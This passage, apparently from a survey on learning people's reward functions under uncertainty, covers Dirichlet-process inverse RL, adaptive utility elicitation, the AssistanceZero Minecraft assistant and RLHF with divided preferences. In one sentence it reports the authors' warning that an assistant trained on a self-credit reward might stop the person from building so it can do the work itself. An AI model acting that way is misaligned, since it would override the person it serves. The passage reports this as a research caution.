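where $E$ is the value of $I$ that chance alone would produce with groups of these sizes, and $M$ is the number of pairs that share a group in one sorting, averaged over the two sortings. Perfect sorting scores 1 and random sorting about 0. Putting everyone in one group also scores 0. With ten trajectories from each of two types, moving one trajectory to the wrong group lowers the index to 0.80, and putting one in a group of its own lowers it to 0.90.

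### Where pooling helped

The simulation where Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's three-level learner beat the flat one had up to 20 tasks, with one demonstration each. They varied the demonstrator's β from 2 to 8 and averaged the results over 100 runs. With 20 tasks, even the flat learner could find policies better than the demonstrator's own, since noisy choices can still reveal what someone is aiming at. The three-level learner did clearly better than the flat one.

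In another test, on a short chain of states, they spread ten demonstrations over one, two, five or ten tasks. The three-level learner's advantage over a learner that only imitated the demonstrator grew with the number of tasks, because the imitator has fewer demonstrations to copy for each task, while the upper level can still use all ten to estimate where rewards tend to be.

In 2012, Choi and Kim tested their Dirichlet process sampler on an 8×8 grid divided into 16 blocks, each with its own reward. They generated between 2 and 12 trajectories of 40 steps from each of three reward functions with mostly zero entries, and repeated this for ten random sets of reward functions. They compared the sampler with ordinary Bayesian IRL run separately on each trajectory, and with the finite mixture of Babeş and colleagues, capped at three, six or nine types.

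With few trajectories, neither method sorted them well, and both lost about as much value as separate inference. With more trajectories, both did better than separate inference, and the Dirichlet process did significantly better than the mixture under all three limits. It was also better at inferring the reward function behind a new trajectory.

Their second test was a simulated three-lane highway with three drivers. Two liked to go fast and avoid collisions, one in the left lane and the other in the right. The third liked to go slowly and hit other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories. The table gives averages over ten data sets. The last column is the loss on new trajectories from one of the three drivers, chosen at random.

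| Method | Loss on observed trajectories | Groups found | Loss on new trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inference | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
| Mixture, at most 3 types | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| Mixture, at most 6 types | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform base | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, Gaussian base | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

The Dirichlet process cut the loss by about a third compared with separate inference. The mixture with the correct limit of three types had almost nine times the loss of separate inference. It found only 2.2 groups on average, so in most data sets it had merged drivers with different aims. Choi and Kim attribute this to the fitting procedure, which got stuck at a poor solution, rather than to the limit itself. Raising the limit to six removed most of the loss, but the mixture still did worse than separate inference. Pooling the wrong drivers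 was far worse here than not pooling at all, which is to be expected because one of them crashes on purpose.

### Where pooling merged different demonstrators

The third test used the video game *Mario Bros*. Four players supplied three games each. One was an expert who collected coins and killed enemies, one collected coins but avoided killing, one killed enemies but avoided coins, and one rushed through and avoided both. There were no true reward weights to compare with, so the test was whether the learner could identify the player.

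The Dirichlet process found five groups. It put one of the coin collector's games with the expert's and one of the enemy killer's games in a group of its own, which gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.63. The finite mixture found only three groups, whether its limit was four or eight, and its index was 0.33 in both cases.

Choi and Kim count only the first of the Dirichlet process's two departures as an error, and the learned rewards support this. Splitting the enemy killer into two groups did little damage, because both groups have a reward of 1 for killing an enemy and a negative reward for collecting a coin, and differ only in how negative the coin reward is. But the game placed in the expert's group was assigned a reward of 1 for killing enemies, although its player, the coin collector, avoided killing them. The policy learned for the expert's group kills 3.1 enemies per level on average,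 about twice as many as the policy for the coin collector's own group.

Arora and colleagues later addressed the same problem for their onion sorters with a different model of choice. The Boltzmann rule assigns a probability to each action in turn, so the probability of a whole trajectory depends partly on how many choices the demonstrator faced. Arora and colleagues instead give each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This model is called *maximum entropy* because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond matching the average features of the observed behaviour.

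They replace sampling with a single optimisation. If $P(y\mid d)$ is the probability of trajectory $y$ in group $d$, and $\pi_d$ is that group's share of the trajectories, the method maximises

$$-\sum_d\sum_y P(y\mid d)\log P(y\mid d)+\sum_d \pi_d\log \pi_d,$$

while requiring each group's expected features to match those of its members. The second sum is zero when everyone is in one group and −0.69 when two groups are equally large, so it favours having few groups, much as a small α does. The method returns one sorting and one reward function per group instead of a posterior.

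In the simulation, a robot arm replaced the human sorters and followed two reward functions, one for careful inspection and one for quick rolling. Over five runs for each amount of data, the maximum entropy method consistently lost less value than Choi and Kim's sampler, and the finite mixture did much worse than both. With 64 trajectories, the loss was already very low.

The difference was small on the sorting line itself, where 12 of 24 onions had blemishes. With the careful technique, the demonstrator removed four blemished onions, the maximum entropy learner three, and Choi and Kim's sampler two, and none of them removed any good onions. With the quick technique, the demonstrator removed eight blemished onions and four good ones, the maximum entropy learner six and four, and the sampler five and five. When using the careful technique, the maximum entropy learner sometimes picked up and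 put down the same onion repeatedly, because it had learned too low a weight on the feature meant to prevent that.

In most runs the maximum entropy method found both techniques, but in a few it merged them into one. The preference for few groups may have contributed to the mergers, though Arora and colleagues do not give a cause.

### Two types recovered, three confused

In July 2026, Katupilla and Lakshminath tested their own version of the Dirichlet process sampler on a 10×10 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. The reward in each cell is a weighted sum of sixteen yes-or-no features for the colours of the nearest and second-nearest objects. The main test has two types, one that likes being near red objects and dislikes being near blue ones, and one with the opposite preferences. Each type supplied ten trajectories of 20 steps.

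With α = 5 and 500 *sweeps*, each of which reconsiders every trajectory once, the sampler found two groups and sorted all 20 trajectories correctly, for an index of 1. A comparison method that fits one reward function to everyone necessarily scored 0. Under the seating rule, the expected number of types among 20 trajectories is 8.5 at this α, and the probability of exactly two is only 0.04%. The behaviour was distinctive enough to outweigh this prior, but two types with opposite wishes are about the easiest case to separate.

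The outcome depended heavily on how long the sampler ran.

| α | Sweeps | Groups found | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | – | 0.80 |
| 1, 3 or 5 | 300 | 3 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 300 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 300 | 4 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 500 | 2 | 1.00 |

After 300 sweeps, the chain had stopped at the same wrong grouping for α = 1, 3 and 5, although the expected number of types under the prior is more than twice as high at α = 5 as at α = 1. This grouping had three groups and scored 0.46. Any three-group sorting that keeps the two types apart scores at least 0.73, so at least one group contained trajectories of both types. The highest score after 300 sweeps came with α = 7, which produced four groups, twice the true number.

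The sampler also scored higher after 100 sweeps than after 300, so it did not improve steadily. Each setting had one separate run, so the order may be due to chance. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that α = 5 robustly recovers two types, but they report no 500-sweep run with two types at any other α. The results at 300 sweeps also cannot show how sensitive the true posterior is to α, because the chain had not yet reached it.

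A third type, whose members like being near black objects and dislike green ones, posed a harder problem. With ten trajectories per type, the index was 0.58, and changing α to 8, 10 or 15 did not raise it. Much of this type's behavior looked like that of people who liked blue and disliked red. The grid contained no blue objects, so those people could only avoid red, which kept them in a region covering 78% of the grid.

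Katupilla and Lakshminath then searched 20 randomly generated grids and found only one with red, blue and black objects. The index on that grid was 0.48, lower than before. Blue-lovers and black-lovers still followed overlapping paths, and the sampler repeatedly merged the two groups.

A learner that separated the red-lovers perfectly but put the blue-lovers and black-lovers in one group would score 0.55, about the same as these two results. Katupilla and Lakshminath write that the sampler found the correct number of types in all runs, but also that on the second grid it found three groups only between sweeps 150 and 250 and could not keep them. Even where the count was right, many trajectories were in the wrong group, which the count alone could not show.

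This is a milder form of the identifiability problem in the catering example, so no choice of α would solve it. Katupilla and Lakshminath recommend placing the objects deliberately or using a larger grid.

Even when the sampler sorted perfectly, the weights it learned were far from the types' true preferences. Katupilla and Lakshminath scale the true and learned weights to length one and measure the distance between them, which is 0 for identical preferences, 1.41 for unrelated ones and 2 for opposite ones. In the run with perfect sorting, the average distance was 1.36. The single reward function fitted to everyone came slightly closer to the nearest true type, at 1.19. These distances are hard to reconcile with their plot of the weights, which they say shows accurate recovery of the features that matter. A large distance can be harmless if the errors concern features that never affect behaviour,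 such as colours missing from the grid. They do not report an expected value difference, which would have shown whether the errors mattered.

The test was also very small, with 400 steps across the 20 trajectories, and the full run took just over two minutes. Spreading the work over several processors made the run up to 4.8 times faster but introduced a new error. Each processor slightly adjusted its copy of a type's reward function, and the program then treated the copies as different types. With 16 processors, it produced at least 16 groups and an index of 0.04. Katupilla and Lakshminath trace this to the step that merges the copies, and propose having one process make all the adjustments.

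### Smooth rewards and changing goals

Levine and colleagues (2011) used a single reward function rather than a population of them, so they tested the Gaussian process as a prior on the shape of a reward function. Their environment was a 32×32 grid of coloured objects. The reward was positive within three cells of one colour and two cells of another, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. A weighted sum of distances cannot represent this reward. They repeated each test on eight random grids, then applied the learned reward function to four new grids.

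With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian process consistently earned as much as the true reward function would have. With 32 demonstrations, it continued to do well as the number of colours increased to twelve, ten of them irrelevant. A linear maximum entropy method and a method that builds logical combinations of features both did worse.

In a driving simulator, the reward was for going as fast as possible without passing police cars at high speed. On the roads used for training, the Gaussian process was only slightly better than the other methods when the features were discrete, but on new roads it was much better. The other methods had found rewards that reproduced the behaviour without depending on the right features. Levine and colleagues also had people demonstrate the same rule, so the intended reward was still known. The Gaussian process did about as well with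 them as with simulated drivers.

They acknowledge that they chose tasks that would be hard for linear methods, and that they would expect a linear method to do about as well if it were given the right features. They also generated the simulated demonstrations with the same choice rule that their learner assumes. In 2013, Choi and Kim changed that rule in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method learns which combinations of yes-or-no features matter, without fixing the number of combinations in advance.

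When the demonstrators acted optimally on the coloured grid, the two methods did equally well. When the demonstrators took a random action a fifth of the time, regardless of the stakes, the Gaussian process did worse. Both methods wrongly assumed that these demonstrators would rarely make serious mistakes, and Choi and Kim suspect that their method tolerates such noise better. On the highway, the Gaussian process did slightly better. How the two priors compared depended on how the simulated demonstrators made mistakes.

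In 2012, Michini and How used the seating rule to group the steps of a single demonstration by subgoal, the state the demonstrator is heading for. They tested this in a 20×20 grid with walls and counted the observed steps at which the learned policy chose a different action from the demonstrator.

In the first test of Michini and How's method, the demonstrator visited three places in turn. After 100 iterations the method had located all three, although its assignment of some steps to those places was still uncertain. In the second test, the demonstrator followed one reward function, a weighted sum of six distances, so the method's assumption of separate subgoals was wrong. It still matched the demonstrator as closely as three established methods. In the third test, the demonstrator made a loop through four places. Michini and How's method found all four, while the three established methods,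 which each fit one fixed reward function, did not converge on an answer.

To save computation, the prior includes only the states the demonstrator visited. If the demonstrator were interrupted before reaching their last goal, the prior would give that goal zero probability, and the method would have to explain the final steps some other way. The error might not show up in the score, which covers only steps the method was already given.

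### How closely the demonstrators fitted the models

Most of these results come from demonstrators who met the learner's main assumptions. In Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's 20-task test, the population, the reward functions and the rule of choice all matched what the learner assumed. They used a different rule of choice in an early test of their samplers, where the demonstrator was a reinforcement learner that occasionally explored at random.

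In the tests with several types, all members of a type had exactly the same reward function, as a Dirichlet process assumes. Choi and Kim's grid departed from their prior in one respect. Most of the true reward entries were zero, but neither of their base distributions favours exact zeros. None of the tests used a population whose members broadly agreed but differed slightly. For such a population, theory predicts that the number of types inferred will depend on the amount of data.

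Choi and Kim, like Katupilla and Lakshminath, also gave every type the same number of trajectories. Neither study tested how often the seating rule leads the learner to misread members of small types, as an experiment with 19 trajectories of one type and one of another would have. In all the studies of types, the reward functions were weighted sums of features that the learner had, so no principal cared about anything missing from the learner's list.

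The mismatches that researchers did test gave mixed results. Michini and How's method still worked when there was only one reward function. The Gaussian process worked with human drivers, but it did worse when the chance of a mistake didn't depend on how much was at stake.

Another limit is that most methods for learning several reward functions still handle only discrete states, according to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) say that few Bayesian methods handle continuous states because of how much computation they require. Their alternative uses a neural network to place similar trajectories close together, groups them without requiring the number of groups in advance, and then learns a reward function for each group. It sorted trajectories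 and recovered rewards better than a recent neural method that does require that number.

Sorting by behaviour first would not have separated the blue-lovers from the black-lovers, because they behaved alike. It can also separate people who want the same thing but go about it differently. Mone and colleagues accept this, and count different strategies for one task as different modes of behaviour. Their groups therefore do not quite correspond to types of principal.

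### Scores that ignore uncertainty

None of these studies measures deference. The learner receives a fixed set of demonstrations, infers reward functions and acts on them. It cannot ask a question, wait for approval or be switched off. Milli and colleagues measured whether a simulated robot followed orders, but their simulations had a single principal and no second-order prior.

The scores could not have detected differences in deference anyway. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a system that must commit to a policy needs only the mean of its posterior. The expected value difference measures the quality of that policy, not how sure the system was. For example, suppose the irreversible action is worth 1 to a type A principal and −2 to a type B. A system that gives type A a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.7 would both act and get the same score. But Δ is 0.2 for the first and 0.6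 for the second, so the second has three times as much to gain by asking.

Two of the studies come close to addressing the question. Levine and colleagues suggest that a system could avoid situations where reward variance is high, or tell the demonstrator which situations need more demonstrations, but their experiments used only the mean. Choi and Kim built a small program that displays the probability that a player belongs to each known group or to a new one. A system could use the probability of a new group to decide when to ask. However, their method overestimates this probability, so the system would ask too often.

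## Studies with people: priors learned from earlier users and tested on new ones

Unlike the simulated learners, which could only observe, some systems in studies with people could also ask questions, and a prior could help determine which questions to ask and when to stop. Because people's true reward functions are unknown, researchers evaluate these systems against long interviews or people's later answers, or by how much work they save people.

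### Utilities from a prenatal clinic

The earliest of these studies used interviews with pregnant women at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. Two tests, amniocentesis and chorionic villus sampling, could detect Down's syndrome before birth. Chorionic villus sampling was more accurate and could be done earlier in pregnancy, but it carried a higher risk of miscarriage. The best choice depends on how a woman feels about a miscarriage, about having a child with Down's syndrome and about knowing early. The usual practice was to recommend testing to every woman over 35, regardless of these feelings.

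The interviewers measured preferences with the *standard gamble*. A woman chooses between getting an outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. The $p$ at which she has no preference is her utility for that outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method covers only about ten outcomes per hour, and the interview included 22 of the full decision's 66 realistic outcomes. Of the 70 women, 51 completed it.

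In *Utilities as Random Variables* (2000, posted online in 2013), Chajewska and Koller fitted a mixture of Gaussians to those 51 interviews. Each Gaussian describes a type of woman, with its own average utilities and its own pattern of which considerations interact. Chajewska and Koller put second-order priors on the shares of the types and on each type's mean and covariance, but kept only the most probable description of the population, as in empirical Bayes.

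Models with several types fitted much better than a model with one. The best model had three types, the most that Chajewska and Koller tried, so more types might have fitted even better. Their tests on artificial data are a reason for caution about what the types were. With 10 to 100 simulated people of two types, the method always found the same pair of interaction patterns, whatever the true ones were. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to get the patterns right or nearly right. Chajewska and Koller say their own database is too small to reveal the true structure.

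They suggest two uses for the fitted population when a new patient arrives. The system can check whether her answers are unusual and, if so, ask more questions in case she made a mistake. It can also smooth her answers by moving them towards the typical ones. These uses can conflict. Suppose utilities for some outcome average 0.8 in the population, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the interview adds error with the same standard deviation. If a woman answers 0.4, the smoothed estimate is 0.6. If one test is better for her when her utility is above 0.5 and another when it is below, smoothing has reversed the recommendation. Her answer is 2.8 standard deviations from the expected one, so the system should also ask again. But she would have to answer 0.4 four times in total, with independent errors, before the estimate fell below 0.5.

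### Choosing what to ask the next patient

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used a fitted population as the prior for each new patient. Their system repeats four steps:

1. Find the strategy that is best for the patient's average utilities under the current distribution.
2. Estimate how much she would lose, on average, by following it instead of the strategy that is best for her true utilities.
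3. If that expected loss is below a set threshold, recommend the strategy and stop.
4. Otherwise ask the most valuable question, update the distribution and start again.

Each question asks whether the patient prefers an outcome $o$ to a gamble with a given probability $s$ of the best result. Her answer shows whether her utility $U_o$ is above or below $s$. Writing $V$ for the expected utility of the best strategy given what the system knows, the question is worth

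$$P(U_o>s)\,V(U_o>s)+P(U_o<s)\,V(U_o<s)-V.$$

This is the same kind of quantity as the incentive to defer, Δ, except that the person answers a question about one outcome instead of deciding on the whole action. The system doesn't have to try every value of $s$, because Chajewska, Koller and Parr prove that, when the utilities are independent, the most valuable $s$ is always one at which two strategies are equally good.

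They divided the 51 women into five groups, fitted the prior to four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group once. Because the database was small, they used a single Gaussian without correlations instead of a mixture. The results are therefore evidence for learning a prior from earlier patients, but not for sorting patients into types. The ranges in the table cover mothers of different ages.

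| Stopping threshold | Average number of questions | Most questions | Average loss of utility | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

A few questions were usually enough in a model with 108 possible outcomes. Some recommendations were poor, which the averages don't show. A loss of 0.28 is as bad as exchanging the best outcome for a gamble with a 28% chance of the worst. The stricter threshold reduced the largest loss by more than two thirds and required about four or five more questions on average. The system tended to overestimate the remaining loss, so it was more likely to ask too many questions than too few.

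*Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) took an earlier approach to the same data, grouping women by which strategy was best for them. It used 55 women's utilities and a model with 18 sensible strategies, only four of which were best for anyone. Women with the same best strategy often had very different utilities, so these groups are not types of principal. A decision tree could place a new patient in a group after at most six easy questions, compared with 22 full assessments. The adaptive system with the looser threshold lost about as much utility as these trees but asked far fewer questions.

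In both studies the "new" patients were women whose utilities were already in the database, and their answers were taken from those records, so they included none of the mistakes a person using the system might make. The adaptive system treats every answer as exact, so one misunderstood question can permanently rule out a patient's true utility. However, it chooses questions that are fairly easy to answer. The first was on average 0.41 away from the point where the woman would have had no preference, and the third was 0.13 away.

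*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives each kind of wrong answer a fixed probability and each question a cost. Boutilier's main criticism is that valuing questions one at a time can miss the value of a sequence. Suppose an alternative treatment is better than the standard one by $x_1+x_2-1.6$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and the patient knows both. Its expected advantage is −0.6. Learning that $x_1=1$ raises this only to −0.1, so no single answer can change the decision and each question appears worthless. But asking both questions is worth 0.1, because a quarter of the time both are 1 and the alternative is better by 0.4.

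Letting the patient choose the treatment would also be worth 0.1. When Δ is positive, a system that looks only one question ahead could still calculate that asking is useless. Boutilier solves this by planning the whole conversation as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), whose hidden state is the patient's utility function and whose actions are questions and final decisions.

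### Teaching a robot to play mini-golf

In their mini-golf study, Bıyık and colleagues used a Gaussian process prior that was not learned from earlier users. The robot started with the same prior for each person, so the study tests the form of the prior and the choice of questions, but not transfer between people.

The robot shows two shots and asks which is better. It chooses the pair that maximises

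$$H(\text{answer})-\mathbb E_r\big[H(\text{answer}\mid r)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $r$ is the person's reward function. The first term is large when the robot cannot predict the answer. The second is small when the person would find the answer obvious. If the robot gives each answer a probability of one half because it doesn't know what the person wants, and the person has a clear preference, the answer provides one bit. If the two shots are identical, the answer is just as unpredictable but provides nothing.

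Under the prenatal study's rule, an answer has value only if it could improve the decision. Under the golf robot's rule, information about which of two bad shots is worse also has value. That information helps predict preferences in general, but gathering it can use up questions that would have helped the robot find the best shot.

Ten people aged 19 to 28 took part. Each gave the eight targets different scores and then answered 50 comparisons in shuffled order. The robot controlled the speed and angle of its shot but did not know where the targets were. Three versions of the robot learned from 15 comparisons each, and the last five comparisons tested their predictions. Afterwards the robot played the best shot according to each version, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

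| Reward model and questions | Correct predictions | Rating of final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

Both differences from the top row are statistically significant on both measures. With five test questions per person, 74% is 37 correct answers out of 50 and 62% is 31. That is a difference of six answers, so the ratings show the benefit more clearly than the predictions do.

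The task was hard for a linear model by design. Several targets were in the middle of the robot's range, and a reward linear in speed and angle is always highest at the edge of that range. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process did about as well as the linear model.

The linear robot's failure also shows how a wrong prior can keep a robot from asking the questions that would expose its error. The robot chose the questions that were most informative under its own model, and these compared shots near the edges. It had little reason to ask about the middle, where the answers would have contradicted the model.

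### A builder that has seen other people's houses

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant that infers what a person wants while working beside them, instead of asking explicit questions as the prenatal and golf systems did. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from blocks in an 11×10×10 grid, following a plan that only the person can see. Both earn one point for each action that brings the building closer to the plan and lose one for each that takes it further away.

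There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Nobody could list a probability for each plan, so each game starts with a house drawn from a dataset that participants in an earlier study created when asked to build any house they liked. The distribution of houses in this dataset is the assistant's first-order prior, which training treats as known.

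A neural network learns this prior implicitly. It uses both players' actions so far to predict which kind of block belongs at each position in the grid. After each training game, Laidlaw and colleagues adjust the network to give the true plan a higher probability. Its predictions start from what houses are usually like and adapt to the particular house as the person builds. The network predicts each position separately. If the walls are equally likely to be all stone or all wood, it gives each wall position an even chance of either, and its predictions reflect that the walls match only after someone places the first wall block.

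Early versions of the network overfitted to the most recent houses in their training. To keep those houses from dominating the prior, Laidlaw and colleagues penalised the network for departing from its earlier predictions.

The assistant uses the predictions to plan by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible sequences of moves:

1. It picks one of its own actions to try, favouring actions that look promising or that it has seldom tried.
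2. It draws the person's next action from the network's predictions of what people do.
3. It works out the resulting building and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted plans.
4. It continues until it reaches a new situation, has the network estimate the value of that situation, and uses the result to update the actions that led there.

The averaging in step 3 determines how cautious the assistant is. If the network gives a 70% chance that a stone block belongs in an empty position and a 30% chance that the position should stay empty, placing the block has an expected reward of 0.4. If the chance that the block belongs there is below 50%, the assistant is better off doing something else, such as watching the person for longer.

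Separating prediction from action made a large difference. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that learns directly from rewards. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The table shows the results from 1,000 games with a simulated person and houses not used in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by assistant |
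|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

The person placed or broke 21% fewer blocks with AssistanceZero and completed more of the house. Turning off the search after training did not reduce the benefit, so the network had learned to choose good actions without it. Removing the network's memory of earlier steps eliminated most of the benefit.

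PPO performed best with a reward altered to count only the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because an assistant trained on it might stop the person from building so it can do the work itself.

### The model of the builder

The simulated person in those results imitated real players. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models of human players, using 18 recorded games by five people. One model, close to the Boltzmann-rational model used in most of the theory, predicted people's actions far worse than the imitators did. It was also much too efficient: building alone, it finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with efficient models like this one were the least helpful when paired with other simulated players.

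The most useful model of the person combined imitation with planning. It finished 26% of a house in three minutes and predicted actions nearly as well as pure imitation. When this model simulated the person, the final assistant reduced building actions from 245 to 179.

This result supports the theoretical warnings about wrong models of choice, at least for building houses. It also means that the assistant's second main assumption, about how people act on their goals, came from five people.

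### Sixteen people and three assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested AssistanceZero with 16 people. Each received a different house from the test set and built it five times: once for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants, in an order that varied between people. The assistants were AssistanceZero, an experienced human player, and a network that first learned to predict builders' actions and then to imitate a human helper. Participants rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

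| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Network imitating a human helper | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The imitating network learned from only nine recorded games of human help, so its low rating is weak evidence of what imitation could achieve with more data. The comparison with working alone is fairer, and it shows that an assistant with a learned prior can help real people in a game far larger than any in the earlier work.

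Participants particularly liked how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too tall, and when the participant broke one block, it removed the others at the same height. It could do this because walls in the dataset usually have a level top and people rarely break a block that belongs in the plan. The prior thus let one correction fix several mistakes.

The assistant had no separate rule for accepting corrections, and the person could not order it to stop or tell it in words what was wrong. It changed course only because its estimate of the plan changed when the person broke a block. The study could not show whether this would also happen against a strong prior, because all 16 plans came from the same dataset as the training houses.

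### When someone wants an unusual house

Suppose a participant wants a courtyard with no roof, but the assistant, after seeing four walls, gives this a probability of 1 in 1,000. It places a roof block and the person breaks it. If people break half of the wrong blocks they notice and 1% of the right ones, this multiplies the odds on a courtyard by 50. That raises its probability to only 5%, so the assistant would put the block back. If the person breaks it again and the two actions count as independent evidence, the probability rises to 71% and the assistant leaves the roof open. With a prior of one in a million, the person would have to break the block four times.

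A real network may do better or worse than this. Training pushes its predictions towards the correct posterior for games like those it has seen, but not necessarily for a building unlike any in the dataset. It never gives a courtyard a probability of exactly zero, but if the probability is far too small, the assistant can act for the whole game as if it had ruled the courtyard out. Researchers could test this by asking people to build whatever they like, or by assigning them bridges and ruins, and counting how often the assistant undoes the same correction.

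A system could also detect that its prior does not fit. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac expect that a robot would typically lose confidence and stop acting after a person makes a move that makes little sense under any goal the robot considers, such as placing a block far from the others. They tested their approach only in theory and simulation, not with people. Chajewska and Koller's check for unusual patients has a similar purpose. AssistanceZero has no such check, and its network returns a prediction for every position, however strange the building is.

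Mistakes in Minecraft also do little harm. Placing a wrong block loses one point, the same amount a right one earns, and the block can be removed in one action. The assistant can therefore place a block whenever the block is more than 50% likely to be right. If placing a wrong block lost 50 points, the assistant should act only above 98%, and its success would depend on whether it could tell 98% from 90%. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test how accurate its probabilities were near certainty. The decisions in the prenatal study were serious, but no woman acted on the system's advice.

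The prenatal study is also the clearest example of sampling from a population that leaves people out. All the women had come to one centre for counselling about prenatal tests, so the database contains little information about women who would never consider a test. It can also miss rare preferences within the group that came for counselling. If 2% of these women are of a particular type, a random sample of 51 has a 36% chance of including none of them.

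A learned prior can also stop a system from asking the people it is wrong about. In the earlier example, the average utility was 0.8, the standard deviation was 0.1, and the recommendation changed at 0.5. Suppose a woman who follows the wrong recommendation loses the distance between her utility and 0.5. Under this prior, even a perfectly accurate answer would prevent an average loss of only 0.00004, so the system makes its recommendation without asking. If 5% of the women at another clinic have a utility of 0.4, each of them loses 0.1. The average loss from not asking is then at least 0.005, more than a hundred times the loss the system calculated.

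## Preference data for language models: one average person, several types or a continuum

AssistanceZero used houses people had built to learn what they want. Developers of language models mostly use comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Each person usually contributes only a few choices, so what a system infers about them depends heavily on its designers' assumptions about how people differ.

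### One scorer for everyone

The standard reward model uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is the Boltzmann rule for two options:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The difference between the two scores is therefore the log-odds of choosing A. The model uses the same $r$ for everyone, so it treats all disagreement as noise. This is the assumption in the bottom row of the nine-principals table, where all principals share one type.

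Suppose 60% of people favour answer A with log-odds of 1, so they choose it 73% of the time. The other 40% favour B with log-odds of 3, so they choose A only 5% of the time. A then wins 45.8% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting scorer rates B 0.17 higher than A, even though most people prefer A. The scorer would give the same result if everyone were identical and nearly indifferent, but nobody here is nearly indifferent.

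The scorer does not recover the average reward either. If log-odds measure how much people care, B is better by 0.6 on average. If the minority's log-odds rose from 3 to 10, B's average advantage would grow to 3.4, but its advantage in the fitted scores would reach only 0.25, because the minority already chose B nearly every time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous choices. The paper also analyses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on the choices without a separate reward model. When people differ, DPO ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each answer beats the alternatives. That ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward. If the majority's log-odds were 2 and the minority's were 5, A would win 53% of comparisons although B would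 be better by 0.8 on average.

### A second vote from the same person

Asking each person to compare A and B twice can distinguish the divided population from one in which everyone is equally close to indifferent, which single votes cannot do. Suppose that each person's two choices are independent given their preference. In the divided population, 32% of people would choose A both times. If everyone were the same nearly indifferent person, the share would be $0.458^2$, or 21%.

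Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this in general. They code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and define *persistent disagreement* τ as the variance between people in their average answer. It equals the covariance between two answers from the same person, and

$$P(\text{two people disagree})-P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves})=\tau/2.$$

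In the example, two strangers disagree 50% of the time and one person asked twice gives different answers 27% of the time, so τ is 0.45.

Some people may also have no preference, or may not want to choose, and a form that requires an answer hides this. An even split of votes could come from people who all choose at random, from two groups with firm and opposite preferences, or from people who would all have declined to answer. Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging out the noise in the first case, personalising in the second, and asking more or abstaining in the third. They prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases. Repeated votes identify τ, and an option to abstain identifies the share of people without a preference. A system needs both to tell all three cases apart.

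Whether the population is divided or nearly indifferent also determines whether the system should let the person decide. Suppose the system can either show B, the better default in the example, or let the person pick an answer, and people pick as noisily as they did in the data. The incentive to defer (Δ) is 0.38 in the divided population and −0.08 in the nearly indifferent one, where the person's choice can't raise the payoff and lowers it if they pick the worse answer by mistake.

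Collecting repeated votes takes time. In a setting like the one Saravanan and colleagues simulated, their guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated pairs to classify one question with 95% confidence. The guarantee is conservative, but even in the simulations, classification took a few dozen repeats and a few dozen answers with an option to abstain, alongside 512 ordinary votes. A person who remembers their first answer may also repeat it, which would look like a firm preference. Most models of individual users avoid repeated questions by combining one person's choices on different prompts and using a neural network to infer what those choices have in common.

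### Types and the length of a ranking

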